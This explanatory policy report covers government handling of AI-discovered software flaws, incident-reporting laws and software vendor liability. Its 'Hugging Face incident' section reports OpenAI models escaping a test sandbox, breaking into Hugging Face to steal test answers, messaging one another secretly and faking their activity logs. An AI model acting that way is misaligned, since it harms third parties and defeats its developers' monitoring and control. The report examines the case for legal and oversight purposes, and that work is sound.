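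The clearinghouse gives no new legal protection to people or companies that report flaws. A senior official said that the 2015 Act makes the clearinghouse possible and that without renewal the effort is "fundamentally challenged", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It is uncertain whether a report sent through a university platform meets the Act's rule on channels. The June order won't fill the gap, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, wants Congress to add protection for companies that report their own flaws. He warns in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that they may otherwise keep quiet, especially while a flaw has no fix.

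When Gold Eagle launched in July, the White House (2026) announced that the programme was already receiving flaws and setting priorities. CISA published a fact sheet in August. As of early December, no figures on flaws received, patches distributed or time saved appear to be public, so it is impossible to tell whether the programme has sped up any repairs.

Several experts doubted that it would. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should instead restaff CISA, which Congress had put in charge of this work. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist, argued that the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships, and that CERT/CC, the university team behind VINCE, lacks the analysts for such a large programme, so reports could wait there for weeks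 or months. Moussouris also pointed out that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an obvious target for spies and criminals.

Officials have replied to some of this. CISA says it helps run Gold Eagle and that the clearinghouse supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. A spokesman for the institute that operates VINCE said it would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC's staff. At the launch, officials were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaks. None of these replies deals with the shortage of people to handle reports once they are ranked. Based on Anthropic's figures, the delay appears to be worst at that stage.

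Gold Eagle may be most useful late in a flaw's life. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, thinks good models have made false reports less of a problem, but that the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Unlike a volunteer maintainer, agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting this month. If Gold Eagle had told Birch on 10 August that attackers were already robbing hospitals through Norfield's upload page, Birch might have restarted its servers that night. Moussouris's request for a baseline is also easy to meet. The government could publish the current typical time from report to fix, then measure it again in a year.

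### Could the government keep a flaw for spying?

The Department of War, which helps to manage Gold Eagle, includes the NSA, an agency that protects sensitive American systems and breaks into foreign ones. An unrepaired flaw endangers the American systems but can help the agency get into the foreign ones. The NSA once kept a flaw in Windows secret for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and a month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's stolen exploit. That May, attackers used it in WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide among unpatched computers and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

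The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then say whether they have an interest in it. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence or police work against how widely people use the software, how much harm an attack could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. A board with members from agencies including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws that the government has kept secret.

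The charter covers only newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and it treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. Norfield knew about its missing check after 8 June, so coordinated disclosure seems to have had the odd effect of taking the flaw out of the charter's review process. An intelligence agency that saw the report could not stop Norfield from issuing a fix, but the charter would not require a review before the agency used the flaw against a foreign hospital or company in the two months before the patch.

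It is less clear what happens if a developer sends a flaw to Gold Eagle before anyone tells the vendor. Because the flaw is new and not public, it could qualify for review, and the reviewers could decide to keep it secret, which would defeat the purpose of reporting it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* aims for CISA, the vendor and the finder to disclose at the same time, which leaves no obvious place for a vote on secrecy. But no public rule appears to guarantee that reports to Gold Eagle stay out of the review process or away from the NSA's hackers.

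The 2015 Act offers a better argument against misuse because it lets the government use a shared indicator only for listed purposes, which don't include gathering foreign intelligence. A developer whose report qualifies under the Act could object if the NSA turned the finding into a weapon, but the developer would first have to find out, and the NSA is unlikely to tell it.

The process most clearly applies to flaws that the government finds using a developer's model. NSA teams that simulate attacks to test security had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing but lost it in June, according to an official's account relayed by Defense One. Any new flaw they found would seem to need a review. But the charter has exceptions for agreements with outside partners and for sensitive operations, and developers' agreements with the government may well include secrecy terms. Outsiders can't check whether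 an agency has relied on an exception.

The process also has a problem of scale. The government disclosed 39 flaws through it in fiscal year 2023, according to the first public figures, which did not include how many it kept secret. Anthropic reports as many flaws in two days. A board that debates cases one at a time can't handle thousands, so agencies would have to rely on general rules about which flaws to disclose.

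AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. A secret flaw is useful only until others find it. In 2017 RAND estimated that outsiders discover about 6 percent of a stockpile within a year, while a Harvard paper from the same year put the figure at 15 to 20 percent for some common software. Both studies predate models that can search large programs by themselves, and the double discovery in PHP suggests that the rate has risen. An agency might respond by using its flaws quickly or by disclosing them sooner, which would be better for hospitals.

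The Treasury could remove most of the worry by promising that the government will use everything Gold Eagle receives for defensive purposes only. CISA's model disclosure policy for federal agencies already makes this promise to outsiders who report flaws in the agencies' systems. The NSA would lose some chances to exploit flaws, but only flaws that companies had shared to get them fixed.

### The request to pause cryptography research

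The same conflict arose in a more difficult form in early December 2026. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and software updates secret and authentic. The two developers had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

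On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. Because the findings are secret, outside cryptographers can't yet check the claim that there is no immediate threat.

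Ordinary disclosure works badly for a flaw in a widely used encryption method. Norfield can repair its own upload page in a week, but nobody owns the encryption method, which may be built into browsers, bank cards and medical devices from thousands of vendors. Replacing it takes years, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would mostly help attackers. That is a reasonable basis for the NSA to ask for caution.

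The NSA may have another motive, since it reads foreign communications and benefits from weaknesses that nobody else knows about. Its history makes suspicion reasonable. In 2014 NIST withdrew its recommendation of a method for generating random numbers, after leaked documents led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. The reported request fits either motive, since both would give the NSA an interest in controlling the research.

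The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She seems right about research, since if two American developers stop, a developer elsewhere can still find the same weakness and has no reason to tell NIST. Keeping the details of an attack secret for a time is easier to defend, if someone other than the NSA decides how long. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process can't make that decision, because it governs what the government does with its own knowledge, not what companies may study or publish. NIST and the engineers who maintain encryption software are better placed to plan a replacement, but they can start only after someone tells them which method is weak.

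## When is reporting to government compulsory?

Compulsory reporting mostly applies to the victim of an attack or the maker of the attacked product. The few reporting duties written for AI developers apply only to very severe harm. No law appears to have required OpenAI and Anthropic to tell the US government about the weaknesses they found in cryptography. A developer that sees a criminal writing an exploit for Norfield's program usually doesn't have to report it either.

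### Sharing and reporting

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes sharing from reporting. Companies, researchers and governments continuously share information with one another to learn and to prevent harm. A company reports an incident to an authority within a set time so that the authority can oversee the industry, and the information normally flows one way.

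A company can legally decline to share threat information, but it may face a penalty if it fails to make a required report. Legislators can therefore demand reports without offering any protection in return.

According to the slides, information-sharing schemes should avoid triggering reporting duties by accident. If an engineer's call to a rival developer about a model's odd behaviour counted as the discovery of a reportable incident, the engineer's employer would soon want a lawyer to approve every call.

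### Who must report what

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical-infrastructure law of 2022 (not yet in force for companies) | Operators in 16 critical sectors | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | Exempt from public-records law | No direct fine; subpoena, then court action |
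| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from state public-records law | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Broadly as in California | Same definition | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | Broadly as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
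| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | Providers of those models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since 11 September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Actively exploited flaw; severe incident affecting a product's security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Authorities can restrict circulation | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

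The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, after the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, when the government had to rely on victims' cooperation, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies still don't have to comply. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. The White House review can take up to 90 days, according to Fein, Skeath and Leslie's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026), so it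 could last until the end of December.

The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. These include every company in a critical sector that is too big to count as a small business. Information technology is one of the sectors, so the leading AI developers would probably be covered. But a company would have to report only the incidents it suffers itself. If Alder Hospital were covered, it would have to tell CISA about the theft of its records, but the AI developer would not have to report the theft, even though its logs show how the attackers did it.

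The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves the same gap. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and loss of control of a model, and both count only if somebody dies or is injured. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, under certain conditions. A criminal using a model to rob a hospital normally fits none of these. New York and Illinois have copied the definition word for word, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). New York revised its act in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

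The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines for the first report. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general models since August 2026. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment does not appear to have changed the duty on general models.

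The Cyber Resilience Act would have made the most difference to Norfield. Suppose it had applied in July, and Norfield also sold the upload program in Europe as ordinary software, not as a medical device. The AI developer's letter of 8 June would not have triggered a report, because nobody was known to have used the flaw. Once Norfield learned how the attackers had got into Alder, it would have had 24 hours to send a warning. It would also have had to tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. That notice would have been more useful to a hospital like Birch than a report to an agency. The reporting duty covers products sold before the Act's security requirements begin to apply.

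### The Hugging Face incident

In summer 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The company had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models could install software packages only through an internal service that ran a product called Artifactory.

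The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). They inferred that Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, might have the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into its servers, and took the answers from its production database. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it before OpenAI made contact.

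An outside review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research followed in late August. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

CIRCIA did not apply because its rule was not final. If the rule had been final, Hugging Face might have had to report as the victim. OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion into its own network only if it had substantial effects there. New York's law had not taken effect either.

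The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began less than two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Even if the incident had happened in October, the duty might not have covered the flaw in Artifactory. Under the Act, a flaw is actively exploited if a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission, and the maker of Artifactory could argue that a model trying to pass a test is not a malicious actor. That seems a poor reason not to report a flaw, since the next to exploit it may be a criminal.

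SB 53 was in force, but only its reporting trigger for deceptive models could have applied. For that trigger, the model must deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and do so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met all of these conditions. Public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

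On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A later review, which described faked logs, is much stronger evidence of deception. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

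The state's conclusion therefore depends mostly on catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt, the financial damage was limited, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control. OpenAI's models did both, though the harm was far below the required scale. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the condition was met, which is a problem because the law gives a company 15 days to decide.

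The EU's code of practice fits the incident better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the code, so it probably owed the AI Office a report within five days of learning that its models were involved. OpenAI could still have argued that the Act's own definition requires more serious harm, or that the prototype was never on the European market. The Commission couldn't yet impose fines in July. Whether OpenAI filed a report does not appear to be public.

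Most of what the public knows came from voluntary disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before the public knew whose models were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. OpenAI also reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker and began notifying the owners of other services where its models had used exposed credentials. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later published a 23-page account to which OpenAI contributed.

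This was far more than SB 53 would have required. A report under that law needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. But OpenAI could choose what to leave out. The outside reviewers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its investigation had worked. They looked at only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

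### Can a report be used against its author?

CIRCIA gives the reporting company the strongest protection, because it limits how claimants and regulators can use the report. A company can lose much of this protection if it ignores a request for information from CISA, which may then issue a subpoena and pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators.

California's SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests but does not prevent anyone from using them against the developer. The Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies. The state's attorney general could use it to argue that a developer broke its own published safety rules, which is a separate violation. New York's law largely follows the same model.

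Under the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a company's liability. This would protect Norfield for sending a warning, but not for leaving out the check on file names. The 2015 Act gives similar protection in the United States. The EU AI Act has confidentiality rules but appears to have no equivalent protection.

A developer that reports under SB 53 has a good reason to write as little as the law allows. Legislators could encourage fuller reports by copying CIRCIA's protection for the report itself while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. Victims could still prove their case from e-mails and logs.

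### Does compulsion work?

The German website is a good argument for compulsory reporting because the company did not volunteer the information. KQED similarly points out that developers that had disclosed nothing by July may still have had incidents. Meta has since disclosed some. Compulsory reporting would also keep the more candid companies from being the only ones to face public criticism.

Older laws provide some evidence that compulsory notices can reduce harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states as they adopted laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 percent. But those notices went to people who could cancel a card or watch their accounts, whereas a report to an agency helps only if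 the agency acts on it.

A deadline can also produce a nearly empty report. Criminals attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, in February 2024. That July, the company gave the federal health department a placeholder figure of 500 people affected. The eventual total was about 190 million. Listed American companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and some filed reports under the heading for material incidents before deciding whether theirs qualified. In May 2024, an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked companies to use a different heading in such cases.

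Fear of lawsuits makes reports less informative. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from putting their findings in writing. As a result, a company may have no good technical account of a breach to give to an agency.

Arnold and Llerena would deal with these problems by making the first report easy and requiring reports for a broad range of events. A company would send a simple notice while still containing an incident and provide details afterwards. Companies could have to report unexpected model behaviour, signs that a model has advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures before anyone was hurt. They could cover less urgent events in periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to investigate, because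 officials often won't know what to ask until after something has gone wrong.

This is a better design than SB 53's, which requires a developer to settle difficult questions about deception and catastrophe before it has to report anything. It would produce more reports of trivial incidents, but they would take little effort to write. Power to investigate matters more, because it would let someone other than OpenAI decide which 18 days to examine. California's attorney general announced an investigation only after OpenAI had made the incident public.

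SB 53 has two other ways to bring problems to light. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law also protects safety staff who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Neither guarantees that the state will learn of a problem, because a developer that assesses less has less to summarise, and an employee may not see the whole incident.

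In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The legislative session ended a week later, and no change to SB 53's reporting triggers appears to have passed, although WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlights a new state-recognised framework for auditing AI. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, which don't depend on a company recognising its own incident. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, accept that California still needs to ensure that government gets enough information about serious incidents, but regard SB 53 as a critical first step.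 Outsiders can't tell whether the law has produced any reports until the state publishes its first annual summary, due from January 2027.

### Duplicate reports and unpatched flaws

American companies already face many overlapping requirements to report cyber incidents. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 at the federal level, administered by 22 agencies. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a utility may have to report the same attack to several agencies, each with its own definition and deadline. Writing these reports may take up time that the people who understand the attack need to stop it.

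CIRCIA exempts companies that have already made a substantially similar report to another agency, if that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But Fein and colleagues note that CISA's proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the final rule fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Companies have not yet seen the final text, so they can't judge how well it fits.

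CISA also has to read the reports it receives. Participants in its public meetings in June warned that a broad definition of an incident could lead to too many reports of little value. In November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for describing attackers' behaviour in standard terms, which should make it easier to link attacks on different victims. But the form won't replace the staff CISA has lost, and NIST warns in its slides against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the ability to respond.

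Incident reports, like the flaws that Gold Eagle collects, are dangerous to store because they may describe an organisation's systems, defences and unfixed flaws. CISA has acknowledged this concern and invited suggestions on how to ask for less information.

This problem is sharper in Europe, where vendors must report an actively exploited flaw even if no patch exists yet. In October 2023, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the draft rule, asking that vendors report only after a fix or other protection was available. The final law keeps the 24-hour deadline, but the national team that receives a report may, for security reasons, delay sharing it with other countries.

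The collection will be much smaller than the critics' phrase "database of unpatched vulnerabilities" might suggest, because it won't include most of the unrepaired flaws that Anthropic has reported to maintainers unless attackers start using them. But each flaw in it will work against real targets, which makes it unusually valuable to a spy. The letter's signatories also asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, but the final law appears to contain no such ban.

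## When does a software vendor have to pay under US law?

Reporting an attack to an agency doesn't pay for the damage. Suppose the criminals who copied Alder Hospital's patient records in July also locked its servers. Alder turned ambulances away for nine days, lost $11 million in income and spent $4 million on recovery. The attackers got in through the missing check in Norfield's upload page. Norfield had known about this flaw for 34 days, so Alder wants Norfield to pay the $15 million.

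Alder would probably lose, because several separate American rules make a claim like this hard to win. Vendors face "essentially no liability" when flawed code causes only financial harm, according to Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025), an article in New York University's law review.

### What the licence leaves

Alder would have a good contract claim if Norfield had promised that its program was secure, but few vendors promise that. A typical business licence disclaims implied warranties, which are promises the law otherwise reads into a sale, such as the promise that goods are fit for their ordinary use. It also excludes liability for lost income and caps any remaining claim, often at about a year's fees. If Alder pays Norfield $120,000 a year, that cap would limit its recovery to less than 1 percent of its loss.

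A court can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract term, but Musser reports that courts routinely enforce software vendors' terms, even in take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A court will probably be less sympathetic to a hospital with its own lawyers than to a consumer.

In many states, such terms don't protect a vendor from liability for fraud or gross negligence, which is an extreme lack of care. Alder's lawyers would therefore argue that the 34-day delay was grossly negligent. But Norfield reproduced the fault, ranked it and started on a patch, which suggests it was overstretched rather than reckless. Alder would need stronger evidence, such as an e-mail telling staff to ignore the letter.

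Some vendors accept limited responsibility. According to the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of CrowdStrike's March 2026 annual report, the security company typically promises that its cloud services will meet general industry standards. For customers of one service, it also covers some of the costs of a breach, and it has bought insurance against those claims. So a vendor can price some cyber risks, though probably not the harm caused by a hospital closing for nine days.

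### When the only loss is money

Alder could try to get around the contract by suing for negligence, but the economic loss rule generally prevents people from recovering money they lost through someone else's carelessness unless they also suffered an injury or damage to their property.

Courts justify the rule differently for strangers and for customers. With strangers, judges worry that one mistake could lead to endless claims. If Alder's closure ruins the café across the street, the café's suppliers and their employees lose money too. A customer could have bargained for protection in the contract, so Norfield's lawyers would argue that Alder accepted the risk when it signed the licence. That argument is unconvincing if Norfield offers every hospital the same licence and refuses to change it.

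The rule varies by state. In 2014, after criminals stole card details from the retailer Target, a federal judge examined the law of eleven states and concluded that in six of them the rule did not, on its face, bar the customers' claims. Florida applies the rule only to product liability cases. Alder's chances could therefore depend on which state's law governs its claim.

Alder might also argue that the attackers damaged its property (the servers and the data on them). A recent case against Intel shows how courts can reject this argument. Intel fixed a security flaw in some of its processors with a patch that slowed them by up to 50 percent, and buyers sued for negligence. The judge dismissed the negligence claims because any damage to the computers was not separate from damage to the processors inside them. Alder has a slightly better case because its servers are separate from Norfield's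 program. But if engineers can wipe the servers and use them again, a court may decide that nothing was physically damaged.

### Is software a product?

If Norfield's program counts as a product, Alder could bring a strict product liability claim without having to prove carelessness. Courts disagree about whether software sold on its own is a product. They are more willing to apply product law when software controls a physical object. Musser cites cases over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a faulty chip. In another case, parents blamed a baby monitor's software for their child's death. They lost because their expert evidence was inadequate, but the court accepted that a better-supported claim could succeed.

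Alder would gain little even if it won this argument, because the economic loss rule also applies to product claims. Courts have long left repair costs and lost profits from a failed product to the contract.

Strict liability for software may also be less strict than it sounds. In many design cases, the claimant has to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Norfield clearly could have made its upload page safer by adding one check. The difficult question is how hard it should have looked for the mistake, and to answer that, the court must again ask whether the vendor was careful.

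### The attacker's crime

Norfield would also point out that criminals, rather than Norfield's programmers, closed the hospital. American law rarely requires one party to protect another from a third party's crime. Courts have refused to hold a fertiliser maker liable for a terrorist bomb, or the maker of Tylenol liable for capsules someone had poisoned.

Landlords are an exception. In 1970 a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord responsible for an assault on a tenant because he had stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about earlier assaults in the building. A software vendor is in a similar position in some ways, since only Norfield could repair the upload page and Alder had to trust it to do so. But the court relied heavily on what the landlord knew. Every vendor knows that hackers exist, and that knowledge is probably too general to create a duty.

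In its letter of 8 June, the AI developer was much more specific and told Norfield exactly how an attacker could get in. The letter would also help Alder prove causation. A later crime can break the legal link between a careless act and the harm, but it usually doesn't if the crime was foreseeable. A federal judge took roughly this approach in 2020, in a case about a hacker's theft of customer data from the bank Capital One.

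Alder must still show that greater care by the vendor would have kept the criminals out. Suppose a careful vendor would have released the patch on 1 July. If Alder, like Birch, normally needs at least twelve days to test a patch and restart its servers, the criminals would still have got in on 12 July. Birch's own delay might reduce its compensation, since most states award less to a claimant who was partly at fault.

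### If a patient is hurt

Suppose an ambulance carrying a stroke patient had to drive another forty minutes because Alder was closed, and the patient lost the use of an arm. The patient's claim would avoid the obstacles that would probably defeat the hospital's claim.

| Obstacle | Alder, claiming lost money | The patient, claiming for an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Probably reduce the claim to a small sum | The patient never agreed to them |
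| Economic loss rule | Bars the negligence claim in many states | Doesn't apply to a bodily injury |
| Whether software is a product | Makes little difference | May remove the need to prove carelessness |
| Duty to guard against crime | Doubtful, though the June letter helps | Also doubtful, but courts recognise a general duty not to create risks of physical harm |
| Causation | An earlier patch would have kept the attackers out | The same, and the delay caused the disability |

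The last point is often the hardest to prove, because strokes also disable people who reach a hospital quickly. In 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had been diverted during a ransomware attack on a Düsseldorf hospital. They concluded that they couldn't show the delay had killed her.

A patient may also prefer to sue the hospital, which has insurance and a clear duty to care for patients. In Alabama, a mother sued Springhill Medical Center after her baby was born with severe brain damage during a 2019 ransomware attack and later died. She alleged that the attack kept staff from seeing warning signs on a monitor. If Alder had to pay a patient in a similar case, it might want Norfield to reimburse it, but Norfield would again rely on the licence.

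### Claims against real vendors

Claims tend to do better when they allege more than a careless flaw, such as an update the customer never agreed to or a false statement about security. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court over losses of roughly $500 million.

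In May 2025 the judge let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass, which means using a computer without permission (The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta says that CrowdStrike would have noticed the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. Skipping such a test is easier to call gross negligence than releasing a patch slowly. The trespass claim is based on Delta's statement that it had not agreed to automatic updates of this kind. A trespass claim wouldn't help Alder, because Norfield didn't enter anyone's computers.

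Reports of the ruling conflict on whether a fraud claim also survived. The Star says a narrowed one did, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge dismissed fraud along with product liability and deceptive practices. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects to win or to owe only "single-digit millions of dollars". According to CrowdStrike, the two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026. No award to Delta appears to be public.

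Other people who sued over the same update did worse. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a judge had dismissed airline passengers' claims in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides state-law claims about airline services. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026. The same court dismissed an investors' suit in January 2026, and the investors didn't appeal. Over two financial years, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters, after subtracting expected insurance payments. It also offered customers free or extended services. These costs are small compared with the outage's estimated $10 billion in losses, most of which other people bore.

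The litigation over MOVEit is closer to Alder's case. In 2023, criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from many organisations. In July 2025, a federal judge allowed claims for negligence and breach of contract to proceed against its vendor, Progress Software, but dismissed some claims under state consumer protection and other statutes, MLex (2025) reported. The judge did not decide whether Progress was liable.

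Meanwhile, organisations that held the stolen data have been agreeing to settlements. According to Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*, Cadence Bank agreed in December 2025 to pay $5.25 million. A Nebraska bank followed with $2.4 million in March 2026, and Bank of America and the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $2.5 million in April. The April deal covers nearly 200,000 people, which comes to about $13 each before lawyers' fees. An operator like Alder can therefore end up compensating its patients for a vendor's flaw.

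The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, took a different approach in 2023 when it sued SolarWinds and its security chief for misleading investors and having poor internal accounting controls. Russian spies had secretly altered the company's software updates to break into its customers' networks. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, as Downes, Friedlander and colleagues (2024) explained in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*.

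The judge called it "untenable" to treat cybersecurity controls as accounting controls, according to JD Supra's *SEC v. SolarWinds*. The judge let the SEC continue only with its claim that a statement on the company's website misrepresented its security, including its password policies. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025 and can't bring the case again. Its *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's "discretion" and mentions no payment. Investors had already settled a private suit for $26 million in 2022. Neither case was about compensating the customers whose networks the spies had entered.

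Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe the government three times its loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower who brings a successful case typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million under the Act over gene-sequencing machines it had sold to federal agencies for more than seven years. The government alleged that the company knowingly neglected security when it designed the machines' software and falsely said the software met recognised standards.

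Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations that government agencies had paid for secure products and received insecure ones. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* does not describe any attack through the machines. A former Illumina director who brought the case received $1.9 million. The settlement was the first of its kind over a medical manufacturer's product security, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hardening Software Security* (2025), and it included no finding of liability. Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle similar claims about video surveillance software.

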